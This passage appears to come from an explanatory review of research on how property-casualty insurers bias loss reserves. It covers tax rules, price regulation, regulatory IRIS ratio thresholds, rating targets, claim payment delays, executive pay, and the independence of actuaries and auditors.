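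An accounting rule called SSAP 101 provides a sharper test. It made insurers recognize and measure the risk that the tax authority would reject their deductions, so managers had less to gain from an inflated reserve, but it did not change the cost of car accidents or lawsuits. A Lingnan University study, described in InsuranceNewsNet's *New Findings from Lingnan University in Risk Management Provides New Insights*, found that private insurers overstated their reserves less after the change. Their reserve errors fell by 0.8 to 1.1 percent of assets compared with public insurers, which implies that each gave up a tax benefit of $1.79 million to $4.4 million a year. The rule gave insurers little reason to make fewer honest mistakes, so this is some of the clearest evidence that managers choose part of the error. The main doubt is whether something else affected private and public insurers differently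 at the same time.

According to Best's Review's *Loss-Reserve Deductions* (2011), the Internal Revenue Service has similarly claimed that some insurers intentionally and systematically overstated their reserves. It stepped up its challenges to insurers' deductions from 2008, pointing to a recent run of reserve reductions across the industry. Those reductions are weak evidence of intent on their own, because reserves would also fall if claims turned out cheaper than expected.

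### Regulated prices

In some US states, regulators limit what insurers can charge, most often for car insurance and workers' compensation. Researchers have tested both predicted responses, which are that insurers set low reserves to show they can afford to charge low prices, or high reserves to show they can't.

Nelson (2000) studied 755 insurers from 1989 to 1993 and found more under-reserving where price regulation was stricter. She attributed this to implicit discounting. An insurer that expects to pay $100 in three years might record only $86.40, which would grow to $100 at 5 percent interest. US accounting rules generally require the full $100, so the reserve looks too low five years later even if the insurer predicted the claim perfectly. Nelson argued that competition leads insurers to price and reserve this way, and that they discount more under strict regulation.

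Grace and Leverty reached the opposite conclusion in their 2010 study. They argued that Nelson's tests left out other influences on the reserve error. When they included these, they found that insurers with more of their business under strict price control recorded higher reserves. Eastman notes that their 2012 study found the same.

Grace and Leverty also looked at how the effect varied between insurers with low and high reserve errors. Most of it came from under-reserved insurers that became less so, which means "over-reserving" describes the result only loosely. For these insurers, strict price control brought the reserve closer to what the claims eventually cost. A motive to inflate an estimate can therefore partly cancel a motive to shrink it, which matters when judging the harm.

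Zhang found that price regulation had no overall effect on reserves between 1996 and 2007. Mutual insurers under strict price regulation set higher reserves for claims from earlier years but lower reserves for new claims. Zhang suggests that they might have been resisting the regulator with one figure and trying to please it with the other. This explanation is consistent with both theories, but many other results would be too.

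The evidence favors Grace and Leverty, since their tests control for more and their finding held in a second study. But the effect has changed sign with different statistical controls and disappeared in another period, so it would be unsafe to predict its direction at any particular insurer. Business under strict control also differs from other business. If its claims are harder to forecast in ways the tests don't account for, some of the measured effect could be honest error.

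### Errors hidden inside a sound total

All the studies so far look mainly at the insurer's total reserve. But US rules treat a dollar of reserve differently depending on where the insurer records it, so Goh, Kamiya and Lou (2025), in *How do insurance companies manage reserves?*, also studied how the error is distributed among types of insurance, called lines of business, and among accident years.

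Tax authorities assign each line and accident year a discount factor, which determines how much of the reserve the insurer can deduct. For risk-based capital, regulators assign each line a factor based on how far reserves in that line could fall short across the industry. An insurer can therefore gain by moving part of its reserve from one line to another.

The invented example below shows how, with amounts in millions of dollars. It assumes that the insurer must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its car liability reserve and 40 percent of its medical malpractice reserve, and can deduct 95 percent of the first reserve and 80 percent of the second. The real capital formula is more complicated.

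| | Car liability | Medical malpractice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reserve | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded reserve | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reserve error | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Required capital, honest reserve | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Required capital, recorded reserve | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Tax deduction, honest reserve | 95 | 80 | 175 |
| Tax deduction, recorded reserve | 114 | 64 | 178 |

The insurer has cut its required capital by $6 million and raised its tax deduction by $3 million. If claims cost what it honestly expected, its total reserve error is zero, and it will look accurate in a regression that uses only the total. Here the tax and capital rules reward the same shift, but they can also conflict.

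Goh and colleagues used this difference between the rules to tell motives apart. Insurers with a strong tax motive should place their errors according to both line and accident year, because the discount factor varies with both. Insurers that want a better capital ratio should place them according to line. Managers who only want to smooth profit should leave no systematic pattern in where the errors fall, because a dollar of error in any line has the same effect on total profit.

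EIN Presswire's *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025) reports a sample of 45,197 observations from 2000 to 2012, each covering one company's reserve for one line in one year. The researchers used fixed-effects regressions, which remove lasting differences of the kind described at the start of this section, and also used changes in regulatory policy. They found that tax and capital motives both affected the overall size of the reserve errors and how insurers distributed them.

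Differences in error between lines of insurance would be weak evidence of bias, because malpractice claims are harder to predict than car claims, and a line with a bad record tends to carry a high capital factor. It is more useful to compare insurers that have more to gain from a biased estimate with those that have less. An honest actuary may misjudge malpractice claims, but the mistake shouldn't depend on how much the employer would save from a lower estimate in that line. If insurers that need capital also have weaker actuaries, that could explain some of the pattern, but it would not so easily explain why errors also follow the tax factors.

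The press release concludes that regulators should monitor how insurers distribute their reserves, not just the total. They can do this with Schedule P, which breaks the figures down by line of business and accident year. But one company's figures can't show whether anyone planned offsetting errors such as Nationwide's for 2006.

### Revisions that keep going the same way

Beaver and McNichols (1998) looked for bias in the sequence of an insurer's reserve revisions. If an insurer sets a reserve using everything it knows, later revisions should be unpredictable, because only new information can cause them. An increase this year should not help predict whether next year brings another increase or a decrease.

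They found substantial serial correlation in the revisions that insurers disclosed to the US securities regulator. Each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before it. The insurers' reserves had therefore left out some information available at the time. According to Zhang, they concluded that insurers manage the reserve figure intentionally.

Investors apparently anticipated part of the revision that an insurer would report a year after its balance sheet, and adjusted the share price for it. Beaver and McNichols found that the revision helped to explain the insurer's market value, even after they accounted for its earnings and the book value of its equity. This fits the models in which readers correct for bias on average but can't tell exactly how large it is at each company.

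Persistent revisions are weaker evidence of intent than the response to a tax rule, because cautious forecasting can also produce them. Suppose the true development factor rises from 2.0 to 2.2 and stays there, and an actuary always uses the average of the last three observed factors. The actuary will use 2.00 in the first year, 2.07 in the second, 2.13 in the third and 2.20 in the fourth. The first three estimates are too low, and the insurer has to revise each one upward, even though nobody tried to make the accounts look better.

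## Statistical studies of weak insurers and regulatory thresholds

Researchers can use the IRIS ratios to test whether insurers under-reserve to avoid closer regulatory scrutiny. Four unusual ratios usually trigger that scrutiny, so if insurers do this, under-reserving should be heaviest at those that would otherwise have just reached four.

### How IRIS screening works

State regulators can't examine every insurer each year, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) calculates ratios from each insurer's annual statement to help them start with the companies most likely to be in trouble. The table lists the twelve ratios that Eastman used for 1992 to 2008, with the limits from NAIC's *Insurance Regulatory Information System (IRIS) Ratios Manual* (2024). The last column, worked out from the formulas, shows how each ratio changes if an insurer records a lower reserve this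 year.

| Ratio | Unusual at | Effect of a lower reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Gross premiums to surplus | 900% or more | Improves |
| Net premiums (after reinsurance) to surplus | 300% or more | Improves |
| Change in net premiums | 33% or more, up or down | None |
| Surplus aid (the boost from reinsurers' commissions) to surplus | 15% or more | Improves |
| Two-year operating ratio (claims and expenses, less investment income, as a share of premiums) | 100% or more | Improves |
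| Investment yield | 5.5% or more, 2% or less | None |
| Change in surplus | 50% or more, −10% or less | Usually improves |
| Liabilities to liquid assets | 100% or more | Improves |
| Premiums owed by agents to surplus | 40% or more | Improves |
| One-year reserve development to surplus | 20% or more | Improves if the cut affects old claims |
| Two-year reserve development to surplus | 20% or more | Improves if the cut affects old claims |
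| Estimated reserve deficiency to surplus | 25% or more | Worsens |

Most of these effects arise because cutting the reserve raises surplus. Four of the ratios divide an unchanged amount by current surplus, so they fall. The cut also reduces liabilities and reported losses, and the lower losses improve the operating ratio. The estimated deficiency gets worse because it compares the recorded reserve, now lower, with the amount the insurer appears to need, based on its recent claims.

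Eastman reports that Gaver and Paterson (2004), in *Do insurers manipulate loss reserves to mask solvency problems?*, counted eight ratios that under-reserving improves and one that it worsens. The number improved depends on which claims the insurer understates. By the formulas above, understating only new claims improves seven, and understating older claims as well can improve nine.

The two development ratios make repeated under-reserving harder to hide, because a shortfall in last year's reserve appears in them as the claims come due. The manual says an insurer may be understating its reserves on purpose if its two-year ratio is consistently worse than its one-year ratio. But it also warns that IRIS can't identify a misstatement, since the ratios depend on the accuracy of the insurer's own accounts.

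Some insurers have unusual ratios for innocent reasons. For example, NAIC (2025) notes that the accounting rules for federally backed crop insurance can produce unusual values.

According to GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (1990), a report by the US Congress's audit office, when an insurer had four unusual ratios, a team of seven state examiners reviewed its accounts and wrote a summary, which NAIC sent to regulators in every state. If the examiners thought the problems were very serious, the insurer's home state had to tell NAIC what it planned to do, and NAIC asked the insurer for quarterly accounts. Most insurers NAIC singled out were not about to fail. In 1989 it marked 622 for closer attention, 23 percent of those that filed, while no more than 21 multistate insurers failed in any year from 1983 to 1989.

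An insurer with three unusual ratios could still be reviewed. Examiners also looked at insurers with an unusual change in surplus, or with all three reserve ratios outside their ranges, and NAIC kept some of its criteria secret. Insurers therefore had an incentive to stay below four unusual ratios, but it was weaker than if nothing else had triggered a review.

### Crossing back under the limit

Suppose, ignoring tax, that an insurer has net premiums of $279 million and honestly expects to pay $300 million on its outstanding claims. If it recorded a reserve of that amount, its surplus would be $92 million, down from $100 million a year earlier. Its managers instead trim the estimate for new claims and record a reserve of $297 million.

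| Ratio | Limit | Reserve of $300 million | Reserve of $297 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net premiums to surplus | 300% | 303% | 294% |
| Two-year operating ratio | 100% | 103% | 102% |
| Liabilities to liquid assets | 100% | 102% | 101% |
| One-year reserve development | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Estimated reserve deficiency | 25% | 16% | 19% |
| Number of unusual ratios | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Cutting the reserve by 1 percent, from $300 million to $297 million, brings one ratio back inside its range and leaves the insurer with three unusual ratios instead of four. No actuary could show that $297 million was unreasonable. If the claims do cost $300 million, the $3 million shortfall will add about three percentage points to next year's development ratio.

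Researchers remove the reserve error from an insurer's original accounts and recalculate its ratios to see how many would have been unusual if the reserve had been accurate.

Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, found that weak insurers set lower reserves than others, after controlling for economic conditions outside managers' control. Insurers close to receiving regulatory attention understated their reserves even more. According to Eastman, these were insurers that would have reached four unusual ratios if they hadn't under-reserved.

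Gaver and Paterson found that, among insurers that would have had four or more unusual ratios if their reserves had been accurate, almost two-thirds reported fewer than four. They concluded that reserve manipulation can delay a needed intervention, sometimes for a long time.

The two-thirds figure may include insurers that didn't mean to cross but whose honest estimates proved too low, because the recalculated ratios, like Zhang's corrected profits, reflect bad luck as well as bias. But honest mistakes would also push some insurers the other way, from three or fewer unusual ratios on accurate figures to four or more on reported ones. The case for intent therefore depends on whether favorable crossings are more common than luck would produce.

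Insurers can also improve their ratios in ways that are hard to do by mistake, such as selling investments that have risen in value, issuing shares or cutting dividends. Gaver and Paterson (1999), in *Managing Insurance Company Financial Statements to Meet Regulatory and Tax Reporting Goals*, studied investment gains and share transactions alongside loss reserves from 1990 to 1995. Regulators adopted risk-based capital in 1994, which should have made the IRIS ratios less important. Gaver and Paterson found qualified support for the idea that insurers then made less effort to meet IRIS goals. The evidence was stronger for investment gains and share transactions than for reserves.

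### General weakness or fear of regulators

In *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, Grace and Leverty found strong evidence that weak insurers under-reserve more than others, but their results cast doubt on the claim that insurers do this to avoid regulators' solvency monitoring.

They argue that a weak insurer has many reasons to under-reserve, such as reassuring customers or lenders. Whatever the reason, the lower reserve improves most of its IRIS ratios and may bring the number outside the normal range below four. A researcher could then mistake this side effect for the insurer's aim.

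To separate the two, Grace and Leverty added each insurer's predicted probability of insolvency to the regression. If under-reserving simply increases with weakness, this variable should account for it, and being near the regulatory limit should make little further difference. Eastman reports that the probability of insolvency was significantly related to under-reserving.

GAO's interviews also give some reason to doubt the regulatory motive. Officials at all seven state insurance departments it visited said they generally knew the financial condition of insurers based in their state before the IRIS results arrived. Two of the departments didn't use IRIS at all. If the home regulator already knows an insurer is weak, reporting three unusual ratios instead of four will do little to reassure it.

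There are good counterarguments. GAO found that regulators used IRIS more for insurers based in other states, so an insurer operating across the country could still gain by keeping fewer than four ratios outside the usual range. Controlling for the predicted probability of insolvency may also hide part of a real response to the limit. Eastman, following Grace and Leverty's approach, calculated that probability from the IRIS ratios themselves, so it will usually be higher for an insurer near the limit.

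The invented figures below show why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. They give the under-reserving, as a percentage of assets, that each account would predict.

| Unusual ratios with an accurate reserve | General weakness | Avoiding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0 |

Insurers might under-reserve because they are financially weak or because they want to avoid the regulatory limit of four unusual ratios. Both explanations predict heavy under-reserving at insurers with four or five unusual ratios and less at healthier ones. They differ most for the weakest insurers, because a company with eight unusual ratios can't realistically get below four by trimming its reserve and so has no reason to try. If under-reserving keeps rising as insurers get weaker, general weakness explains the data better, but if it peaks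 just above the limit and then falls, avoiding the limit is the more likely reason.

Researchers could also compare insurers that depend on different regulators. Avoiding the limit should matter more to an insurer that does most of its business outside its home state, whereas general weakness would not obviously produce that difference. Changes in the rules offer another test, but the 1994 change is an imperfect one because IRIS continued afterward and risk-based capital gave insurers a new reason to keep reserves low just as the old one weakened. The weaker result for reserves in the 1999 study is therefore consistent with either explanation.

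Petroni's first finding, that weak insurers under-reserve, is better supported than the claim about why they do it. Eastman notes that Petroni also found it when she measured weakness independently of the IRIS ratios. The finding still doesn't prove intent, because honest optimism can lead an insurer to both charge and reserve too little. The low prices weaken the company, so weakness and under-reserving appear together without anyone trying to hide anything.

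### Insurers that want a better rating

Customers and investors also judge insurers by their financial strength ratings, which assess their ability to pay claims. The best-known ratings come from the agency A.M. Best. Eastman, Eckles and Halek (2017) explain in *Asymmetry in Earnings Management Surrounding Targeted Ratings* that many businesses won't buy cover from an insurer rated below A−. They cite earlier research showing that insurers' sales fall after a downgrade, and fall more for those that mainly insure businesses.

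Eastman's dissertation used 18,680 annual observations of 1,909 US insurers to test whether insurers set reserves to reach a particular rating. Insurers don't announce their target ratings, so Eastman predicted each insurer's rating from characteristics such as size, growth, profits and lines of business. Eastman then treated the most likely rating as the insurer's target.

Insurers rated below their target under-reserved, and those further below it under-reserved more. Being rated above target had no significant effect in either direction. This asymmetry makes sense because a rating above target does an insurer much less harm than one below it.

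The regression also controlled for the predicted probability of insolvency, so general weakness, at least by that measure, doesn't explain the result. The result suggests that weak insurers respond to specific goals as well as to their overall condition, though the goal here is a rating, and regulators may play no role.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. Suppose an insurer's reserve is too low for some unrelated reason. Its reported profit and surplus will look good, so the statistical model will predict a high rating. A.M. Best makes its own estimate of the reserve, and may notice the shortfall and give a lower rating than the model predicts. The low reserve would then have put the insurer below its target, even though it would look like a response to being below target.

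Eastman found a similar pattern when using A− as the target for insurers that mainly cover businesses. This partly solves the problem, because the target no longer depends on the insurer's reported figures. But the actual rating could still be low because A.M. Best had spotted the shortfall. The pattern also depends on the statistical controls, since simple averages of the reserve errors show no strong trend across combinations of actual and target ratings.

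### When the weakness is already known

Once regulators know an insurer is weak, it has less to gain from hiding its weakness. A low reserve will no longer prevent their scrutiny, and it may make them trust the company less. Some evidence suggests that insurers stop under-reserving at this point, or even begin to over-reserve.

Veprauskaite and Adams found both patterns in the UK. They measured weakness by leverage, meaning claims liabilities as a share of total assets. More leveraged insurers generally under-reserved, as in the US, but when leverage reached about 90 percent, insurers over-reserved.

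They suggest that the regulator forced the weakest insurers to be cautious. A law passed in 2000 let the regulator require an insurer to raise more capital or add to its reserves. The explanation is plausible, but the data on reserve errors run from 1991 to 2005, so the law can explain only the later years. Before the law, UK regulators relied on test ratios similar to those in the older US system.

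The way leverage is calculated may also explain some of the reversal. Suppose two insurers each have assets of £100 million and expect to pay £80 million in claims. One records £90 million and reports leverage of 90 percent, while the other records £70 million and reports 70 percent. The first looks more leveraged because it over-reserved. The study's statistical method is designed to limit such feedback, but the finding of over-reserving at very high leverage still deserves more doubt than the finding of under-reserving below that level, because under-reserving lowers reported leverage and so makes that pattern harder to detect.

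The same study found that insurers that bought more reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, made smaller reserve errors. Veprauskaite and Adams attribute this partly to reinsurers' monitoring of the companies they cover. They expected proportional contracts to have the strongest effect, because under these the reinsurer shares every premium and claim and so learns more about the insurer, but these contracts made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the monitoring explanation. The errors may instead be smaller because insurers pass on the large risks that are hardest to estimate.

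A working paper on US insurers instead uses weather shocks to study known weakness. Managers don't choose when a storm hits, so the damage strains an insurer's finances for reasons unrelated to its earlier optimism. After such shocks, smaller insurers and those close to the risk-based capital threshold moved toward under-reserving. Insurers already known to be weak, such as those with low credit ratings, became more cautious, either over-reserving more or under-reserving less.

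The caution of insurers with low ratings fits better with the idea that insurers under-reserve to hide weakness or avoid crossing a threshold than with the idea that weakness alone causes under-reserving. If weakness alone were the cause, these insurers should have been among those that under-reserved the most. Their caution doesn't necessarily conflict with Eastman's result, because an insurer can have a low rating without being below its target. For example, an insurer whose finances suggest a B+ rating is on target if it has a B+.

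The result for smaller insurers could reflect honest error, since storm claims are hard to estimate and a small company may have fewer actuaries and less data. The result for insurers near the threshold is harder to explain this way, unless those companies also had worse forecasters or had suffered unusual kinds of damage. Goh and colleagues found that capital rules affect where insurers place their reserve errors, which adds some support for the view that insurers were responding to the threshold deliberately.

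Direct inspection by regulators also seems to make insurers more cautious. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) describes a study by Reddic, Bisco and Booker, who found that insurers reported more conservative reserves after state-required financial examinations. Managers may have feared being caught under-reserving, or examiners may have found shortfalls that the insurers then corrected. In either case, examiners could look beyond the ratios, which insurers could improve by reporting lower reserves.

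### Paying claims more slowly

Financial pressure can also affect how insurers treat their customers. Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Claim Payment Delays?*, found that US insurers pay claims more slowly after large losses. This changes the insurer's conduct rather than its estimate of what it owes. Delaying payment is much like taking an interest-free loan from its customers.

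Insurers might pay claims more slowly after a disaster because their claims staff are overwhelmed. To make this explanation less likely, Jotikasthira and colleagues looked at losses in one type of insurance and payments in another. Staff who assess storm damage generally don't handle routine claims, so a hurricane shouldn't create a backlog of ordinary car claims.

Insurers with large unexpected catastrophe losses paid their other claims more slowly. Moving from the lowest to the highest tenth of insurers, ranked by these losses relative to premiums, was associated with paying 2.73 percent less of the other losses in the same year. The result held when the researchers looked only at claims from outside the disaster area. Some staff handle both kinds of claim, so a backlog could explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

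The slowdown was more common at insurers with less capital or fewer liquid assets. These companies also refused more claims, and refusals rose after losses in unrelated lines. Insurers that faced more complaints slowed down less, while state penalties for late payment made no significant difference.

Paying claims more slowly after large losses added about $7 million to $9 million to the reserve of an average insurer with $297 million in losses, while higher premiums added about $191 million. The gain from slower payment is small for the insurer, but the delay can be expensive for a customer who has to borrow at credit card rates while waiting.

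Slower payment isn't necessarily illegal. Many states set deadlines for paying undisputed claims, but an insurer may take longer if a claim is complex, the paperwork is incomplete or it suspects fraud. Jotikasthira and colleagues leave open whether the slowdowns they found count as delays in the legal sense.

A slowdown in payments could also make reserves less accurate without anyone deliberately biasing the estimate. In the chain ladder example, the insurer had paid $130 million on its 2025 claims after one year, which implied a total cost of $341.25 million. Suppose it had delayed $10 million of those payments. The same method would then predict a total of $315 million from the $120 million paid, so the reserve would be $195 million. But the insurer would owe $221.25 million, because it would still have to pay the delayed claims. An actuary who knew about the slowdown could adjust for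 it, but one who didn't would honestly recommend a reserve $26.25 million too low.

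## Studies of executive pay, actuaries, auditors and boards

Managers often have a personal stake in the reserve because their pay depends on reported profit or the share price. If they bias the reserve deliberately, the errors should vary with the terms of their pay and shrink when a competent, independent person checks the estimate.

Tests of the second idea all have the same weakness, which is that insurers choose their own actuaries, auditors and directors. Managers who want a low reserve may look for reviewers who will accept one, so a difference between insurers with strict and lenient reviewers may have existed before the insurers chose them.

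### Bonuses with a floor and a cap

Many bonus plans pay nothing until profit reaches a floor, and the bonus stops rising once profit reaches a cap. Healy (1985) studied companies outside insurance and pointed out that such plans can give managers a reason to lower profit as well as raise it.

Suppose an executive earns no bonus on the first $80 million of profit, then $20,000 for each further $1 million, up to a cap of $400,000 at $100 million. The executive can raise or lower the reserve by $10 million and stay within the range that the actuaries accept.

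| Profit with an honest reserve | Bonus on that profit | Best choice | Reported profit | Bonus received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $0 | Over-reserve by $10 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $75 million | $0 | Under-reserve by $10 million | $85 million | $100,000 |
| $90 million | $200,000 | Under-reserve by $10 million | $100 million | $400,000 |
| $110 million | $400,000 | Over-reserve by $10 million | $100 million | $400,000 |

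In the first and last rows, over-reserving costs the executive nothing this year. The extra $10 million in the reserve can then raise next year's profit, increasing the executive's bonus by up to $200,000.

According to Eastman, *Insurer Reserve Error and Executive Compensation* (Eckles and Halek, 2010) divided US insurers by performance and tested how their reserve errors varied with the share of executives' pay that came as a bonus. It found that larger bonus shares went with under-reserving at insurers with adequate performance, and with over-reserving at those with poor or good performance.

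Other motives could explain part of this pattern, since insurers that want to smooth profit or postpone tax would also over-reserve in good years. An insurer smoothing profit would under-reserve in poor years, so over-reserving then looks more like a response to the bonus plan. But an insurer that honestly overestimates its claims also reports a lower profit, which could put it in the poor group if researchers sort insurers by reported results. Neither these motives nor honest error would obviously produce a stronger pattern where bonuses make up more of the pay, which is the best reason to think the bonuses themselves matter.

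Studies of other industries disagree about what managers do to reported profit in poor years. In Healy's account, managers whose profit is far below the minimum for a bonus push it down further. Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995) found instead that managers below the minimum raised reported profit, as would be expected if they were smoothing it.

In *Earnings Smoothing, Executive Compensation, and Corporate Governance*, Eckles, Halek and colleagues (2011) examined the same question using 54 listed insurers from 1992 to 2000. Insurers that paid more in bonuses over-reserved more, by about 0.6 percent of the reserve for each extra percentage point of pay in bonuses. The over-reserving was clear at good and poor performers, but the result for average performers was weaker, so this second study supports the earlier findings better at the two ends of the bonus schedule than in the middle.

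Large bonuses usually follow good years, when insurers have other reasons to over-reserve. Eckles and colleagues controlled for net income, which only partly addresses this problem. But the direct effect of reserves on profit can't explain the link they found between large bonuses and over-reserving, because unintentional under-reserving raises profit and therefore bonuses, which would link large bonuses to under-reserving instead.

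Replacing the reserve error with two measures of accounting quality that researchers commonly use in other industries virtually eliminated the link with pay. Those measures estimate what a company's accounts should have shown, whereas Schedule P shows how the insurer's estimate turned out. Similar behavior in industries without such a record could easily go unnoticed.

### Pay in shares

Executives who own shares or options usually gain from a higher share price, which gives them a reason to under-reserve. Browne, Ma and Wang (2009) found more under-reserving at insurers whose executives' pay was more exposed to the share price. They found no effect from the proportion of pay paid as bonuses or long-term incentive payments. This is consistent with the bonus studies, because under-reserving on one part of a bonus schedule and over-reserving on another can cancel out in an average.

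The timing of a stock award can reverse the motive. Suppose a company awards an executive $1 million of restricted stock, which the executive can sell only after meeting certain conditions. The award comes to 20,000 shares at a share price of $50, or 25,000 at $40. If over-reserving holds the price at $40 until the award and the price then returns to $50, the 25,000 shares are worth $1.25 million.

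Eckles and colleagues found more over-reserving at insurers that awarded more restricted stock. Insurers tended slightly toward under-reserving when executives cashed in options, which executives would want to do at a high share price, but the researchers found this only when they measured the error against assets. New option awards had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the timing explanation, because companies usually set an option's purchase price at the share price on the day of the award, so executives should want a low price then too.

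Fiordelisi and colleagues tested executive pay alongside company motives, since someone studying pay alone might mistake one for the other. In their sample of listed insurers, stock options, tax savings and financial weakness all helped predict reserve errors. They argue that the motives work together. Executives who hide the company's weakness also protect the value of their own stock options, so it may be impossible to tell which was the aim.

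### Differences between types of insurer

Most studies of executive pay cover only listed companies, because others rarely publish what they pay their executives. Eastman avoided this limit by using filings from Nebraska, which requires every insurer licensed there to report its executives' pay. The sample had 455 annual observations of 168 insurers and insurance groups from 2003 to 2005. Bonuses made up 22 percent of executive pay at the average insurer and 26 percent of the chief executive's pay.

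The table shows which kind of error went with a larger bonus share.

| Type of insurer | All top executives | Chief executive only |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, owned by shareholders | Over-reserving | Over-reserving |
| Private, owned by shareholders | Over-reserving | Under-reserving |
| Mutual | No significant link | No significant link |

Eastman concludes that managers of shareholder-owned insurers manipulate reserves to increase their pay, and that managers of mutuals do not. The first conclusion needs caution. The filings don't give the floors and caps of the bonus plans, so theory allowed an effect in either direction, and either would have counted as evidence of manipulation. The results are also hard to reconcile. At listed insurers, a larger bonus share for the company's own actuary went with under-reserving, whereas a larger share for executives went with over-reserving. An insurer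 reports only one reserve, so the two groups can't both have been steering it in these opposite directions to raise their bonuses. The result for actuaries rests on only 78 observations of 34 insurers.

The lack of a pay effect at mutuals is more consistent, but its cause is unclear. Eastman suggests that their managers may receive less of their pay as bonuses, but the average share in the sample was almost the same at all three types of insurer, between 21 and 23 percent. Another possible explanation is that mutuals base bonuses on things the reserve doesn't affect, such as policyholder satisfaction. But in industry surveys from 2012 and 2013, about 80 percent of mutuals had an incentive plan, and the most common measure was profit or net income. Zhang's work on smoothing and Beaver and colleagues' work on avoiding losses also suggest that mutuals do adjust their reserves for other purposes.

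In another essay in the same dissertation, Eastman found evidence that individual managers' styles affect the size of reserve errors and the accuracy of reserves, which may explain some of the variation between insurers. Some managers may be more optimistic than others, which would bias their reserves even if their pay gave them no reason to mislead anyone.

### Actuaries on the payroll

When the NAIC introduced the appointed actuary, it discussed requiring the actuary to be independent of the insurer but left this out of the final rule. The insurer only has to disclose its relationship with the actuary. If an employee certifies the reserve, US auditing guidance also calls for an outside review.

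An in-house actuary knows the insurer's claims better than an outside consultant does, which should make the reserve more accurate. But an in-house actuary also depends on the managers for salary and promotion, which could make it less accurate. Weiss and colleagues tested which effect is larger, using 7,455 annual observations of US insurers from 1999 to 2010. In-house actuaries certified reserves at 28 percent of the insurers sampled. Large companies use them more, and across the US industry they certified about 60 percent of reserves by value.

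Insurers with in-house actuaries differ from others in many ways, including ownership. About half of listed insurers used in-house actuaries, but only 9 percent of private shareholder-owned insurers did. Weiss and colleagues therefore matched each of 1,411 observations of insurers that used an in-house actuary to a similar insurer that used an outside actuary. Paired insurers had the same type of ownership and were similar on most other measures, such as growth, but those with in-house actuaries were still larger and bought less reinsurance.

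The table shows the difference in reserve error between insurers with in-house and outside actuaries, as a percentage of assets. A negative number means insurers with in-house actuaries under-reserved more, or over-reserved less. Weak insurers are those that reported four or more unusual IRIS ratios. The figures for listed insurers are sums of the study's separate estimates and apply to the years before 2002.

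| Type of insurer | Matched pairs | All insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, not listed | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| Weak, listed | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Healthy, not listed | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Healthy, listed | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The gap is largest at weak insurers that are not listed on a stock market. If reserves are 35 percent of assets, as in the earlier example, a gap of 3 percent of assets is almost 9 percent of the reserve. At healthy insurers the gap is too small to matter much. This fits the idea that an actuary's independence matters most when managers badly want a lower reserve estimate.

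Weiss and colleagues argue that investors' scrutiny restrains weak listed insurers. In the matched pairs, these insurers' in-house actuaries made no significant difference, but the figures for all insurers suggest that scrutiny removed only part of the gap. Combining weak and healthy insurers can completely hide the effect of in-house actuaries, as it did in a single regression on the full sample.

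Matching can account only for characteristics that researchers can measure, and they can't measure an intention to report a low reserve. Managers with that intention may prefer an actuary they employ, so the in-house actuary could be a sign of the bias rather than its cause. A regulator could still treat an in-house actuary at a weak insurer as a warning sign. The comparison may also miss some of the insurers that were most successful at hiding their condition, because an insurer that lowered its reserve enough to report only three unusual ratios counts as healthy.

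A Canadian study by Kelly, Kleffner and Li (2012) found no significant link between in-house actuaries and accuracy, but it measured only the size of the error, not its direction. Suppose two insurers with outside actuaries have errors of +2 and −2 percent of assets, and two with in-house actuaries have errors of +1 and −3 percent. The average size of the error is 2 percent in both pairs, so the actuaries look equally accurate. But the first pair's errors average zero, while the second pair is under-reserved by 1 percent on average. The Canadian result is therefore consistent with the bias that Weiss and colleagues found in the US.

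### Actuaries who are also executives

Some in-house actuaries are also officers of the company and help run it. *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* (Kamiya and Milidonis, 2018) compared them with in-house actuaries who were not officers, using US data from 2007 to 2014. Officers typically earn more of their pay through performance bonuses, and they share management's responsibility for profit and tax.

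Both groups over-reserved on average, but the officers did so by less than half as much (1.02 against 2.19 on the study's scale). The officers' average was lower partly because more of them under-reserved, and a smaller proportion of their errors were zero, so the lower average doesn't show that they were more accurate.

Kamiya and Milidonis found that the difference was related to incentives to save tax and manage reported profit. They conclude that managers' aims outweighed the actuary's independence. The comparison is useful because all the actuaries were employees, so differences in access to the company's records are less likely to explain the result. But the insurer decides whether to make its actuary an officer, and a company that already sees the reserve as a tool for managing profit might want the person who signs it on the management team.

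Professional bodies for actuaries largely set the rules on actuaries' independence. Kamiya and Milidonis point out that US law since 2002 has restricted auditors from selling other services, such as consulting, to the companies they audit, but that the restriction doesn't cover actuaries.

### Auditors need actuarial help

Outside auditors must also assess whether an insurer's reserve is adequate. Researchers often measure an auditor's quality by whether it is one of the largest accounting firms. There were eight of these firms until 1989, but mergers and one collapse reduced them to four by 2002.

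Petroni and Beasley (1996), in *Errors in Accounting Estimates and Their Relation to Audit Firm Type*, found no evidence that reserves were more accurate at insurers audited by one of the eight largest audit firms. They mainly measured the size of the error, as the Canadian study did.

According to Eastman, Gaver and Paterson (2001) also found that an audit by one of the six largest firms was not enough by itself to reduce reserve errors. These auditors were less effective when the actuary came from outside the six firms. Grace and Leverty (2013) similarly concluded that a reviewer's independence helps only when the reviewer also has actuarial knowledge.

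A good general auditor can check that the claims data are complete and the arithmetic is right, but without actuarial training would probably struggle to dispute management's judgments, such as whether 2024 was a fluke in the chain ladder example. The result could also reflect selection, because an insurer that pays for both a leading auditor and a leading actuary may already have decided to report cautiously, perhaps to reassure customers or lenders.

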